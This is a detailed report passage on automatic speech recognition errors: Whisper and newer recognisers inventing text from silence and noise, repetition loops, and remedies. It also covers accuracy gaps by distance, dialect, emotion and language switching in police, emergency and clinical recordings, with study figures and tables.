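When a recogniser writes "this guy" for "the sky", anyone who plays the recording can hear why. Invented text, which researchers call hallucination, has no such connection to the sound. To transcribe silence correctly, Whisper's decoder has to produce the end marker immediately. Its training data, which came from the internet, contained few examples of this and may have paired music or silence with unrelated text.

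In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) used Whisper to transcribe more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a collection of recordings for research on the language disorder aphasia. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken, and 38% of those inventions were potentially harmful, for instance because they described violence. In one example, a speaker says that a boy was going to take an umbrella, and the transcript goes on to describe a "terror knife" and the killing of a number of people. Inventions were more common for speakers who paused longer. An Associated Press report in Fortune (2024) brought the problem to a wider public and added complaints from software engineers and other researchers.

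Later studies tested Whisper on recordings without speech, where any output is wrong. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) ran large-v3 on 301,317 clips of everyday sounds, artificial noise and silence, and it produced text for 40.3% of them. "Thank you" made up a quarter of the inventions and "thanks for watching" another tenth, which suggests that the training data included subtitles from online videos. Cutting the same sound to a different length could change the text. In a set of 200 recordings, Whisper invented text for 52% at one second, 12% at ten seconds and 62% at thirty. It may therefore invent words in a police recording during a half-minute car search in which nobody talks.

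Street sounds have the same effect. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, 2026) gives examples in which Whisper wrote "the train is coming up" for a car horn, "thank you" for a jackhammer and "so" for an idling engine. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) tested Whisper on the same collection of city sounds. For newer recognisers, *Whisper-Aware LLM* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assembled 1,000 clips of machine hum, wind and other noise, some with very faint speech underneath, and counted the text the recognisers produced for clips with nothing transcribable in them.

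| Recogniser | Test audio | Clips given text | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 | 301,317 sounds, noises and silences | 40.3% | Barański and colleagues |
| Whisper large-v3 | 42 clips of room tone | 61.9% | Zolkepli |
| Whisper large-v3 | 8,732 city sounds | 76.1% | Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala |
| Whisper large-v3 | the same city sounds | 95–96% | Aparin and colleagues |
| Qwen3-ASR | noise set | 25.2% | Xu and colleagues |
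| Seed-ASR | noise set | 25.2% | Xu and colleagues |
| Fun-ASR | noise set | 29.3% | Xu and colleagues |
| Qwen2-Audio, retrained | noise set | 35.5% | Xu and colleagues |

The two results for city sounds differ by about twenty points, although the model and clips were the same. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala discarded a transcript whenever Whisper's no-speech score was above 0.6. Aparin and colleagues discarded it only if confidence in the words was also low, so more text survived. Zolkepli's rate is 61.9% if only outputs containing words count, and 100% if a lone full stop also counts. Xu and colleagues published no noise-set figure for Whisper, so their table cannot be used to judge whether newer models do better. They also designed the clips to be hard for speech detectors. Still, a quarter to a third is a high rate for much newer recognisers.

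Invented text also appears in the middle of real speech. Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026), in *HALAS*, paid annotators to compare the output of seven recognisers with clips from company earnings calls and mark any words that matched nothing in the audio. Between 21.4% and 43.8% of the clips had invented text or loops, depending on the recogniser. The researchers had picked clips on which the recognisers disagreed most, so these are not everyday rates. Some inventions occurred in clips with a word error rate as low as 6.25%.

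The words that recognisers most often invented in the earnings calls were short and ordinary. "Okay" and "yeah" were among the most frequent for all seven recognisers, and "yes" for six. If an officer asks "Can I look in the car?" and the driver says nothing, an invented "okay" in the pause would read as consent to a search.

### How one error leads to more

The recogniser uses the text it has already produced as input for the text that follows. If it writes "Marlon" the first time a witness says "Marlene", it is more likely to write the wrong name at the next unclear mention. Whisper also has a setting that passes the text of one 30-second window to the next, so a mistake can continue after the noise that caused it has stopped.

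In the extreme case, the decoder gets stuck repeating itself. Once a phrase has appeared a few times in a row, another copy becomes the most likely continuation, and the decoder can keep repeating it until it reaches its length limit. Ginjala and colleagues show Whisper large-v3 replacing a sentence about a man named Boyd and "rank and file officers" with "the 1st day of the 1st day of the 1st day of". A reader will notice the repetition, but the speaker's words are missing from the transcript.

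The researchers blanked 30% of the audio in each recording to see how recognisers behave when sound drops out. The small version of Whisper inserted 51,797 words, 86% of them in loops. The larger Qwen3-ASR model inserted 1,353, 3% of them in loops, but 44% of its insertions were wrong content that could change the meaning. Fewer errors are better, though with so few loops a reader has less warning that the transcript is wrong.

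Loops can also distort an average error rate. Zolkepli tested a version of Whisper that the company Mesolitica had adapted to Malay on real Malaysian speech and found a word error rate of 60.7%. Without the roughly 1% of clips that contained long repetitions, the rate was 33.9%.

Some newer systems process a long recording in one pass, so a loop can destroy much more of the transcript. *Murmur* (2026) reports that one of them, VibeVoice-ASR, lost whole recordings to loops in 2% to 19% of runs, depending on the test set. Cutting the audio into pieces confined each loop to one piece, but the software then had to match speakers across the cuts, the difficulty that Vispute and colleagues measured on dinner parties. For one model on Mandarin recordings, this added 2.5 to 3.9 points to an error rate that takes speakers into account.

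Transcripts can also omit real repetition. *Repetition, Not Length* (2026) joined copies of short synthetic recordings so that the number of repeats was known. Among clips with four or eight repeats, the median Whisper large-v3 transcript had a quarter of the true number. With sixteen or more, Whisper returned no transcript. A recogniser without a language model transcribed the correct number of repeats. At Whisper's rate, someone who said "stop" eight times might appear to have said it twice, which could matter in a case about force or consent.

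### Remedies in the model and in the software around it

Running a speech detector before the recogniser is probably the most effective single safeguard. Barański and colleagues tested this in 2025 on short speech recordings with other sounds added. Without a detector, the word error rate was 104.8%. The Silero detector reduced it to 8.0%, while WebRTC, an older detector, reduced it only to 68.3%. Noise removal did not help with invented words. Any detector will miss some speech, however, such as the woman's quiet "no" from behind a door.

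Another safeguard deletes known invented phrases after transcription. Together with removing loops, it lowered the error rate to 17.1%, and to 6.5% when Silero ran first. But the list has to leave out phrases that people commonly say. It can include "subtitles by the amara org community" but not "okay" or "thank you", the most common invention, so the filter removes text that a reader would have caught anyway.

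Whisper's own software also rejects some text, but Aparin and colleagues explain why so much invented text gets through. By default, the software drops a segment only if the no-speech score is above 0.6 and the average log-probability of the words is below −1. A log-probability of −1 corresponds to a typical probability of about 37% for each piece of text. Fluent invented text usually scores higher than that, so the software keeps it even when the no-speech score is very high.

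Loops are easier to detect. *CAST* (2026), a captioning system for television, looks for a phrase that occurs at least six times in a row, so it doesn't flag a speaker who says "no no no". When it finds a loop, it transcribes the original audio again, and if that fails, it tries splitting the segment. If no repair works, it keeps the first transcript so that a failed repair deletes nothing. In a trial run, the detector flagged 55 of 9,001 segments, just under one per hour of audio.

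Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala found a pattern in the internal values of Whisper's decoder that accompanied invented text, and subtracted it while the model ran. Averaged over three sizes of Whisper and three sound collections, the rate of invented text fell from 31.31% to 2.44%. But with large-v3, the method also rejected 10.5% of clearly read audiobook clips. Applying it only when Whisper's no-speech score was raised cut those rejections to 2.9%, with an average invented-text rate of 3.74%. An ordinary speech detector rejected none of the audiobook clips but left somewhat more invented text.

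Aparin and colleagues made their change in the encoder and reduced large-v3's rate from 86.88% to 27.33% across several noise collections. English transcription became only slightly less accurate. On one Chinese test, the character error rate rose from 9% to 60%, partly because the tool they used to find the relevant patterns had not been trained on Chinese speech.

Developers can retrain a model to invent less text. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) adjusted a small part of the decoder and reduced invented text on non-speech audio by more than 80%. Some developers add recordings of noise and silence to the training data, paired with empty transcripts. Zolkepli tested a model trained with such recordings, the Malay version of the smaller Whisper turbo model, and found that it had become less likely to write anything, whether or not somebody was talking. It produced words on 9.3% of clips of non-speech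 sounds, the lowest rate of the five existing models tested, against 89.9% for large-v3. But it also returned nothing for 58% of clips that contained repeated speech.

Zolkepli added computer-voiced recordings of the phrases Whisper tends to invent, with correct transcripts, to a training set that also contained noise with empty transcripts. Zolkepli compared 33 pairs of retrained models that differed only in whether their training included the spoken phrases. The model trained with them wrote less over voice-free audio in 31 pairs and recovered more of the phrases actually spoken in 32. The best model wrote words on 2.4% of silent clips, down from 61.9%, and on 47.8% of real voice-free clips, down from 99.9%. It recovered 82.7% of spoken phrases, up from 69.8%.

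The silence test has only 42 clips, so 2.4% means one clip. The 99.9% starting point is high partly because most of the voice-free clips were added to the test after large-v3 had produced text for them. Zolkepli also picked the best of 66 models by their scores on the same tests, which tends to overstate the winner's performance. That model's character error rate across 58 languages rose from 30.5% to 39.8%. None of the tests used telephone-quality audio, which matters for emergency calls. The paired comparison is stronger evidence because it shows that the spoken phrases helped across nearly the whole range of training settings.

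Xu and colleagues instead built a model that gives less weight to moments of sound it estimates to be unreliable. It wrote text for 4.5% of their noise files and transcribed whispered speech better than the systems they compared it with. A model can therefore invent less text from noise without getting worse at transcribing faint speech, at least on a test that its own developers designed.

The effects of retraining stay with the model in any program that runs it, but speech detectors, phrase lists, loop checks, confidence rules and code that edits the model's internal numbers are part of the program. Zolkepli points out that vLLM, a widely used program for running models efficiently, lacks Whisper's no-speech threshold, confidence threshold, check for repetitive text and control over whether earlier text carries forward. Settings can matter as much as the model. *Phoneme-identity depth profiles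 do not reliably predict LoRA placement for dysarthric ASR* (2026), a study of people with impaired speech, reports a character error rate of 103.57% for one unmodified Whisper model with the simplest settings. Limiting repetition, considering several candidate transcripts and matching the maximum text length to the clip length lowered the rate by 26 percentage points.

A supplier could move the same Whisper model to cheaper hosting and lose these safeguards without changing the model's name or version. Customers might not find out until errors appeared in their transcripts.

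## Accent, distance and distress: whose speech is transcribed worst

The errors described so far affect some speakers in a recording more than others. In *Developing Speech Processing Pipelines for Police Accountability* (2023), Field, Verma and colleagues used body-camera video and human-typed transcripts of 1,040 vehicle stops that one police department made in a single month. They kept 20 stops for testing, each by a different officer, and used most of the others to give existing recognisers extra training (fine-tuning). The best recogniser, a fine-tuned Whisper large, had a WER of 12% to 13% on officers' speech and 43.6% to 49.1% on the speech of drivers and passengers.

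The software's WER over the whole test was 18.3%, which obscures the gap because it mostly reflects the officers' speech. The averages imply that drivers and passengers spoke only about a sixth of the words, in about two fifths of the utterances, so their turns were much shorter than the officers'. A police force that checked only the overall figure would not learn that the software made nearly one error for every two words a driver said.

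The true loss is probably larger. Human transcribers often marked drivers' speech as unintelligible, and the researchers removed those markers before scoring, so the reference contains only words that a person could make out. Whisper sometimes produced the wrong words when speech was hard to hear. It transcribed a remark about something that had "expired" in December as "The fire started in December," an error that fine-tuning corrected. But where the human transcriber had understood nothing, Whisper produced "It's going to be a bad traffic" both before and after fine-tuning. Field and colleagues warn that the fine-tuned model's invented text is especially difficult to spot without the audio, because it often sounds like things people say at traffic stops.

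### Speech unlike the training data

A recogniser learns from recordings paired with transcripts, and training adjusts it to reduce errors over the whole collection, so a way of speaking that is rare in the collection has little influence on the result. Suppose a recogniser has a WER of 5% on speakers who supply 98% of the words in a test, and 30% on those who supply the other 2%. Its overall WER is 5.5%. Halving the smaller group's errors would lower the overall WER by 0.3 points, about the same as lowering the larger group's rate from 5% to 4.7%.

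An unfamiliar accent can have much the same effect on a word as the fan did in the "fifteen" and "fifty" example, even when the recording is clear. Some speakers pronounce "pen" the way most people in the training data pronounce "pin". The sound is then a better match for "pin", and only the surrounding words can correct the error. They probably will in "I signed it with a pen", but they help much less in "she had a pen in her hand".

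Distance, shouting, crying and impaired speech also make a voice unlike the training data, and a driver at a traffic stop may be far from the camera, frightened and speaking a dialect all at once. These causes need to be separated because they have different remedies. A second microphone helps with distance, for example, but not with an accent that is rare in the training data.

### How much of the gap is distance

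In open air, the level of a voice at the microphone falls with distance. For two equally loud speakers at distances *d*₁ and *d*₂, the difference in decibels is

$$L_1 - L_2 = 20\log_{10}\frac{d_2}{d_1}$$

If an officer and a driver speak equally loudly, but the officer's mouth is 30 centimetres from the camera and the driver's is 1.5 metres away, the driver's voice arrives 14 decibels quieter, with a twenty-fifth of the power. The traffic noise is the same for both. If the officer's voice has thirty times the power of that noise, the driver's has only 1.2 times, so the recogniser gets one clear voice and one barely louder than the traffic from the same recording.

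*BERSting at the Screams* (Tuttösí, Dhillon and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of distance using 98 professional actors, who recorded themselves on smartphones at home. Each actor spoke, shouted and screamed short phrases with the phone close by, then progressively further away, and finally on the other side of a wall or door. The phrases were nonsense, such as "hungry action hippos fruit", so context gave little help in recognising an unclear word. The researchers tested five recognisers on the recordings, a collection called BERSt, and three of the five appear below.

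| BERSt recordings | Whisper turbo WER | Nvidia FastConformer WER | Wav2Vec2 WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone near the body | 22.4% | 33.7% | 65.3% |
| 1 to 2 metres away | 26.8% | 38.9% | 73.3% |
| Opposite side of the room | 32.1% | 44.4% | 85.4% |
| Outside the room | 45.3% | 53.4% | 92.9% |
| Not shouted, all distances | 23.3% | 31.4% | 61.6% |
| Shouted, all distances | 37.4% | 52.3% | 94.8% |

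The nonsense phrases partly explain why all these rates are high. Whisper turbo had a WER of 17.9% even with neutral, unshouted speech and the phone near the body. The differences between rows are more useful than the rates themselves.

Moving the phone from the body to one or two metres away, about as far as a driver is from an officer at the car window, added 4.3 points to Whisper turbo's error rate. Moving it across the room added 9.6 points. In the traffic stops, drivers' error rates were 30 to 37 points higher than officers', so on these figures distance alone would explain between about an eighth and a third of the gap. The ratios also suggest that distance explains only part of it. Putting the phone in another room doubled the error rate, while drivers' error rates were three to four times those of officers.

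That estimate is probably too low for a roadside. The actors' homes were presumably quieter than a road, and distance increases errors more when there is background noise. BERSt's "near the body" recordings also include phones in pockets or bags and microphones covered by a hand, which makes the closest position look worse than an uncovered body camera would be.

Distance probably does not explain the whole gap. Field and colleagues suggest that it is partly because drivers speak rarely and briefly, and short answers also caused problems in the simulated medical consultations. The researchers could not test the two explanations separately with only the officers' cameras. Recording the same stops with a second microphone inside the car would show how much of the gap disappears when the driver is close to the microphone.

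Distance also affects which speaker the words are attributed to. In another experiment, the researchers trained software to find the officer's speech automatically, then transcribed only what it found. The officers' WER was 12.8% when people marked the segments by hand, 31.5% with the best automatic detector and 61.9% with a detector built on an off-the-shelf speaker embedding. The detectors often mistook other voices near the camera for the officer's. They also sometimes rated a second officer, standing further away, as more like a community member. In a report about an arrest, that error could attribute an officer's instruction to the suspect's friend.

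### Dialect, and the recordings used to measure it

The traffic-stop test found no significant difference between Black and white speakers, or between men and women. Fine-tuned Whisper had a slightly lower error rate for Black community members (43.6%) than for white ones (49.1%). The test is much better evidence about differences between officers and drivers than about race. With only 20 stops, one poor recording could shift a comparison between drivers, but it would affect the officer and driver in that stop alike.

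Scott, Liang and colleagues (2025) recount in *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* that in 2020, five major commercial systems had an average WER of 35% for African American speakers and 19% for white speakers.

Li, Cohen and Pakhomov (2024) argue in *Reexamining Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Performance* that the origin of the recordings confounds measurements of these disparities. Much of the evidence comes from the Corpus of Regional African American Language (CORAAL), which now holds interviews from seven places, recorded between 1966 and 2019. Dialect therefore varies together with the decade, the room and the equipment. If the recordings of Black speakers are noisier than those of white speakers, part of a gap that appears to come from dialect is due to recording quality.

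Some replies to this objection are stronger than others. The gap in the 2020 test was just as large when Black and white speakers said identical phrases. This rules out vocabulary and grammar as the explanation, but it doesn't answer the objection, because the recordings of those phrases could still differ in quality.

Scott and colleagues tested this more directly, using recordings from the US Pacific Northwest and keeping the region and recording conditions the same for every speaker. Sixteen people, four from each of four ethnic groups, read words in the frame "write ___ today". In 2022, the researchers ran about four hours of these recordings through four commercial transcription systems.

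| System, as tested in 2022 | African American | White | ChicanX | Yakama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 9% | 7% | 13% | 12% |
| Apple | 24% | 14% | 24% | 24% |
| Google | 26% | 16% | 21% | 23% |
| IBM | 21% | 21% | 35% | 23% |
| Average | 20% | 15% | 23% | 21% |

White speakers had the lowest average error rate, and the difference remained after controlling for recording conditions. The gap between African American and white speakers was five points, compared with sixteen in 2020, but the task and the product versions had also changed, so better-matched recordings may not be the reason. Scott and colleagues describe the gaps as consistent across systems, which slightly overstates the results in the table, since IBM's system had the same error rate for African American and white speakers.

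The choice of product made more difference than the speaker's group. Amazon's highest error rate, 13% for ChicanX speakers, was lower than the lowest rate of any other system. With four people in each group, one unusual voice can move a group's average by several points, so the ranking of the groups is less certain than the existence of a gap between them.

### Pronunciation and grammar

Scott and colleagues conclude that the systems' main problem is handling pronunciation, especially of certain vowels. They found errors concentrated where speakers kept "caught" and "cot" distinct, or merged "pin" and "pen". But everyone in their test read the same words in the same sentence frame, so the test could not have detected errors caused by dialect grammar.

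In *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, Mojarad and Tang (2026) tested how pronunciation and grammar affect automatic transcription, using 10,036 utterances by 223 CORAAL speakers. For pronunciation, they examined words ending in two consonants, where speakers often drop the last one and say "tes" for "test". For grammar, they examined the omission of "is" or "are", as in "They walking too fast", which follows regular rules in African American English. They ran five open recognisers: two sizes of Wav2Vec2, two Kaldi systems and the smallest English version of Whisper.

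Utterances without "is" or "are" had a WER 9.7 to 13.6 points higher than utterances that contained the word. Dropped consonants added at most 3.2 points, and for most of the recognisers this increase disappeared once each utterance counted only once. They mainly made the recogniser less likely to get the affected word exactly right. When both features occurred together, there was no sign that their combined effect exceeded the sum of the two, although the margins of error allow for an excess of up to about four points.

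The analysis gives each speaker a separate baseline, which should remove most of the effect of differences in recording quality between speakers. This also helps answer the objection about recordings, at least for grammar.

Whisper's word error rate was 11.7 points higher when "is" or "are" was missing, or roughly one extra error for every eight or nine words. The simplest explanation would be that Whisper adds the missing word and writes "They are walking too fast", which counts as an error but keeps the meaning, though Mojarad and Tang did not examine what the recognisers wrote at that point. The effect seems to go beyond the missing word, because the recognisers were also less likely to get another word in the same utterance right. Recognisers rely heavily on familiar sequences of words, which help them less when a sentence departs from the expected pattern.

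The small effect of dropped consonants may be an underestimate. Software labelled which consonants the speakers had dropped, and two people who checked a sample of 2,714 words agreed on only 60% of them. Such unreliable labels tend to hide real differences. But the scoring also counted an error when a recogniser wrote a word like "tes" just as the speaker had said it, which would exaggerate the effect.

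Errors on features of an accent or dialect can change what a statement means. The past tense often depends on a final consonant, so "he pushed me" may sound like "he push me" if the speaker drops it, and a recogniser may confuse one event with a habit. Mojarad and Tang cite earlier work by Martin and Tang on the "be" that marks a habitual action in African American English. A recogniser may turn "be comin'" into "became", which would change a witness's account of what somebody regularly does into a different statement about the past.

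Ezema, Chandler and colleagues (2025) studied software that rates how well tutors teach by analysing what they say. Black tutors showed higher-quality teaching talk than white tutors on human transcripts, but this advantage was no longer evident on automatic ones. Fine-tuning the recogniser on Black speech reduced the racial gap in transcription accuracy and its effect on the ratings, but eliminated neither.

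### Accent gaps in newer systems

*Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these gaps shrink as recognisers improve. It compared 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025, including several versions of Whisper and models from Google, Meta and Nvidia. The eight sets of recordings, mostly of people reading aloud, cover regional British accents and the accents of people who speak English as a second language, but not African American English.

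For each set, they compared a standard accent, either mainstream American or southern British, with the accent that had the highest average WER. The average gap ranged from 9 points, between southern British and Irish English, to 26 points, between mainstream American and Vietnamese-accented English in readings from *The Little Prince*. The gap narrowed significantly over time in only two of the eight sets. In one of these, the recordings of British and Irish accents, the gap widened again with the latest releases, and for the newest system it was back at the average for the whole period.

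Some newer systems were much worse than older ones for particular speakers. On one list of short sentences, Meta's MMS had a word error rate (WER) 65 points higher than the preceding Whisper version for people whose first language is Nkore, which is spoken in Uganda. Across all the cases on that list where a newer system did worse than the one before it, WER rose by an average of 14.1 points for Nkore speakers and 2.7 for mainstream Americans.

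Metzger and colleagues trace this to how developers test their systems. Of the 61 evaluations on English test sets in the systems' technical reports, only 12 used a set that deliberately includes a range of accents. A developer who tests only on mainstream American English may not notice when a new model gets worse at transcribing other varieties of English.

These figures show the largest gap because they use the worst accent in each set, so most accented speakers fare better than they suggest. MMS also aimed to cover more than 1,000 languages, and its makers accepted that Whisper would beat it on some English tests. No customer would have received it as an automatic update to Whisper. But a hospital that changed supplier could switch to a product with a lower average WER and give its Vietnamese or Irish patients worse transcripts than before.

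### Shouting, crying and fear

Many of the recordings that matter most contain someone who is upset. In BERSt, shouting added 14 points to Whisper turbo's WER, more than moving the phone across the room did. The older Wav2Vec2 made nearly as many errors as there were words. (BERSt does not include whispering, the opposite problem, which takes away the pitch of the voice and most of its loudness.)

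Whisper turbo's WER also varied with the emotion the actors were asked to express. It was 22.3% for neutral speech, 26.0% for anger, 34.1% for fear and 39.1% for sadness. The actors used the same phrases for every emotion, so the difference comes from their voices rather than their words. Many actors played sadness as sobbing, which the people preparing the recordings found easy to confuse with joy or anger. The order was different for other recognisers, and FastConformer did worst on surprise.

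These recordings are performances, and nobody had yet checked whether listeners heard the intended emotions. A person who is really crying may pause, gulp and leave words unfinished, which an actor reading "fluffy baseboard yogurt division" has no reason to do. But real speech also gives a recogniser some context, which a string of unrelated words does not. It isn't obvious which difference matters more, so the error rates can't be applied to a 999 call, though emotional speech is probably harder to transcribe there too.

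Shouting might also cause the speaker-labelling step to label one person as two. Tuttösí and colleagues found that shouted speech had a much higher pitch at every phone position, while measures of vocal roughness depended mainly on where the phone was. *TRIDENT* (Galbraith, Sutherland and Morgan, 2025), a design for software to support emergency dispatchers, cites a larger rise in pitch from real emergencies. Van Puyvelde and colleagues found that average pitch rose from 124 to 200 hertz in recordings of life-threatening emergencies, including cockpit recordings and 911 calls.

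A speaker embedding is likely to pick up changes of that size. If so, the grouping step could give a man one label while he is calm and another once he starts shouting. It might also put two people who are both shouting under one label, which is the more dangerous error. BERSt could be used to test this, since each actor speaks and shouts the same phrase into the same phone. Tuttösí and colleagues used it to test word and emotion recognition but did not run a speaker-labelling system on it. The recordings show that the voice changes, but we don't know how many wrong speaker labels result.

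### Emergency calls

Callers usually hold the phone close, so distance matters less than it does with a body camera, and distress matters more. TRIDENT, designed for Caribbean emergency services, combines a recogniser tuned to Caribbean speech, software that extracts details such as location and breathing status, and a separate detector of vocal stress. If the recogniser's confidence is low and the caller sounds distressed, the call moves up the queue for a human dispatcher.

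Galbraith and colleagues base their case for tuning on work by Madden and colleagues on Jamaican Patois. The standard Whisper large had a WER of 89% on Patois. The smaller Whisper medium, after fine-tuning, had a WER of 30%. Neither figure comes from emergency calls or from TRIDENT itself. Madden and colleagues also fitted a formula to their results:

$$\text{WER} = 158.06 \times M^{-0.255} \times D^{-0.269}$$

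Here *M* is the size of the model and *D* is the amount of training data. Doubling the data cuts the error rate by about 17%, and doubling the size of the model cuts it by about 16%. Galbraith and colleagues conclude that data helps more than size, though the difference is small. Reducing the WER from 30% to 5%, which they regard as typical for standard English, would take nearly 800 times as much data if the formula held that far and the model stayed the same size. More recordings of Patois would help, but dispatchers will still need the audio for a long time.

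They also argue that stress makes the problem worse by changing how people speak. Many Jamaicans move between Patois and something close to standard English depending on the situation. According to one theory of bilingual speech, both varieties stay active in the mind, and holding one back takes effort. Someone whose house is flooding has less effort to spare, so their speech should shift towards Patois just when they most need to be understood.

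Galbraith and colleagues assume this shift and did not measure it. They draw on psychological theory and on Patrick's research on Jamaican speech, which found that stress influences where people place themselves between the two varieties. They did not compare the same callers when calm and in crisis, and they leave testing the system on Caribbean emergency calls to future work. Their graph of recognition confidence falling as dialect deepens illustrates the theory and does not plot data.

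The assumption is plausible, though. Liang and Wassink (2026), in *This Wasn't Made for Me*, surveyed 215 speakers of under-represented American dialects in Atlanta, the Gulf Coast, Miami Beach and Tucson. Most said they had to keep adjusting to get voice technology to work, and they described switching dialect and pronouncing words with exaggerated care. Liang and Wassink also cite research suggesting that switching dialects takes mental effort.

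People make these adjustments because they know a machine is listening and can see its mistakes. Someone talking to a call handler or a police officer sees no transcript, so they have no reason to repeat a sentence that the software got wrong. That could make automatic transcripts of these conversations worse than a person's experience with a phone assistant would suggest, even if stress does not deepen their dialect.

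TRIDENT's rule for moving calls up the queue doesn't depend on the theory being right. Shouting lowers recognition accuracy in any dialect, so a dispatcher would still have good reason to listen to a call with low transcription confidence and a strained voice. The two signals are the weaker part of the rule. A recogniser can be confident about fluent text it has invented, as the previous section described. Detecting emotion is also much harder on real calls. Galbraith and colleagues cite a test by Deschamps-Berger and colleagues in which accuracy was 63% on a standard research collection and 45.6% on real emergency calls.

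### Accent and impaired speech in clinical notes

The accent studies above scored transcripts, but doctors usually read notes that software has drafted from the transcripts. Draper, Leake and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Clinical Summaries*, tested one ambient scribe in a simulated general practice in Bristol in 2025 and found no statistically significant accent effects in its notes.

The researchers first recorded actors in consultations, corrected the transcripts by hand, and then had synthetic voices read them in American, Chinese, Indian, Irish and Scottish accents. In each consultation, either the doctor or the patient had the accent and the other had a neutral synthetic voice. People with Irish, Chinese and Nigerian accents also recorded some of the patients' lines. This produced 70 consultations. They compared each note with the transcript and counted omissions, factual errors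 and inventions. Differences by accent were not significant for patients (p = 0.851) or doctors (p = 0.98). Omissions were the most common error, and their median was highest, at 3.0, for doctors with Chinese and Indian accents.

This result does not necessarily contradict the gaps of 9 to 26 points in WER, because the two measure different things. A note leaves out most of the conversation, and the language model can often recover the meaning of a garbled sentence. The voices were also clear and easy to understand, with little interference. Metzger and colleagues deliberately reported the worst accent in each set, whereas recognisers probably process several of the Bristol accents often. With 70 consultations spread over so many accents, only a large difference would be detectable.

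The transcripts behind the notes did contain accent-related errors, according to *Clinical AI Scribes Face Speech Variability Test*, a trade-press account of the study. The software confused short function words, put word boundaries in the wrong place and replaced rare words and names. It also misrecognized some final sounds, which affected negation. "I can't feel my foot" and "I can feel my foot" sound almost the same, and a test that compares the median number of errors per note could easily miss a single reversal like this.

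Background noise may matter more to the finished note than accent does. BMJ Future Health's *Impact of acoustic and informational noise on AI-generated clinical summaries* (2025) reports that a clinical scribe generally produced accurate summaries, but made notably more errors, especially omissions, when researchers added acoustic noise. In the interviews for *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, eight clinicians linked wrong terms in their drafts to conditions such as accent or unclear audio, but a doctor correcting a draft can't easily tell those causes apart.

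Draper and colleagues also tested whether the patient's manner affected errors. Actors played the same four complaints in five personality types, and the errors again did not differ significantly. The result was different for impaired speech. The researchers ran public recordings of five kinds of impairment through the same scribe and counted the words it recognised correctly. The recordings did not contain medical conversations, so this part of the study tested only transcripts.

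The scribe was nearly perfect on speakers with a cleft palate, and its results on vowel disorders did not differ significantly from perfect either. It did much worse with phonological impairment, in which a speaker regularly replaces or leaves out certain sounds, such as saying "tat" for "cat". Articulation disorders, which affect how a person physically forms sounds, also caused substantial errors. A scribe could therefore pass an accent check and still transcribe some of a clinic's patients badly, so the researchers recommend reporting results separately for each kind of impairment as well as for each accent.

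## Non-English speech and interpreted conversations

The speakers with accents in the previous section spoke English, so the software only had to identify their words. If the woman at the domestic call speaks Spanish, the software also has to detect the language, handle any switch mid-sentence, and translate her words into English for the report. If someone interprets for her, the recording has an extra voice that is mostly repeating in one language what someone else said in another.

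### Detecting the language

Left on its automatic setting, Whisper chooses one language for each window of up to 30 seconds:

$$\hat{\ell} = \arg\max_{\ell} P(\ell \mid X)$$

Here *X* is the sound in the window and ℓ ranges over the languages Whisper supports. The decoder then transcribes the whole window in the chosen language. Suppose the officer talks in English for 25 seconds and the woman answers "No, él me pegó a mí" ("No, he hit me") in the last two. Whisper will probably choose English, and the decoder might then translate her answer, write English words that sound vaguely like the Spanish, or leave it out.

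A silent translation changes the meaning least, but it's hard to notice. The transcript makes it look as if she answered in English, which could matter if a lawyer later asks whether she understood the officer's warnings.

Sinhamahapatra, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) recorded pairs of people discussing a scientific paper for *MUSCAT*, with one person speaking English and the other German, Turkish, Chinese or Vietnamese. Whisper transcribed one speaker's English question in German and part of a German answer in English. Its word error rate was 12% to 19% when people cut the recordings by hand into single-language pieces, 22% to 23% when a speaker-labelling model cut them, and 27% to 31% when a program cut them mainly at pauses. For English and Turkish, the error rate was 20% with hand-cutting and 57% with the pause-based program.

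The figures for the hand-cut segments somewhat overstate Whisper's accuracy, because the speakers made the reference transcripts by correcting Whisper's own output on those segments. The collection is also only about an hour long. But the translated sentences are clearly visible and are not an artifact of the scoring method.

Cutting the recording at changes of speaker helped because each person kept to one language. It would help less with an interpreter, who switches languages every few seconds in the same voice.

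Letting the user choose the language means the software doesn't have to guess, but the user can choose the wrong one. Van Linschoten, van Loon and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient scribe in general practice*, followed 12 Dutch GPs who tried a scribe for two days each. The GPs said that the wrong language was sometimes selected and that summaries tended to be worse for patients who switched between languages. These are the doctors' impressions, since the researchers did not count errors by language.

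### Switching within a sentence

Many bilingual people mix languages within a sentence, which linguists call code-switching. A patient might say "Me dieron un inhaler" ("They gave me an inhaler"). After transcribing the Spanish words, a speech recogniser is more likely to predict another Spanish word, so it may transcribe an unclear "inhaler" as a similar-sounding Spanish word.

*When Language Learners Code-Switch* (2025) compares the same recognisers on single-language and mixed-language speech in Korean and English. It uses an existing test of mixed speech and a new one recorded by language learners. The mixed error rate counts English by the word and Korean by the character.

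| Recogniser | English only (words) | Korean only (characters) | Mixed speech, existing test | Mixed speech, learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 3.7% | 4.2% | 9.2% | 20.5% |
| GPT-4o Transcribe | 3.5% | 4.0% | 22.6% | 37.9% |
| Qwen3-ASR 1.7B | 4.1% | 4.5% | 24.2% | 22.9% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 5.0% | 4.9% | 34.7% | 49.8% |

These products look nearly equal if you compare only the first two columns. The recordings differ between columns, so mixing languages may not explain the whole increase.

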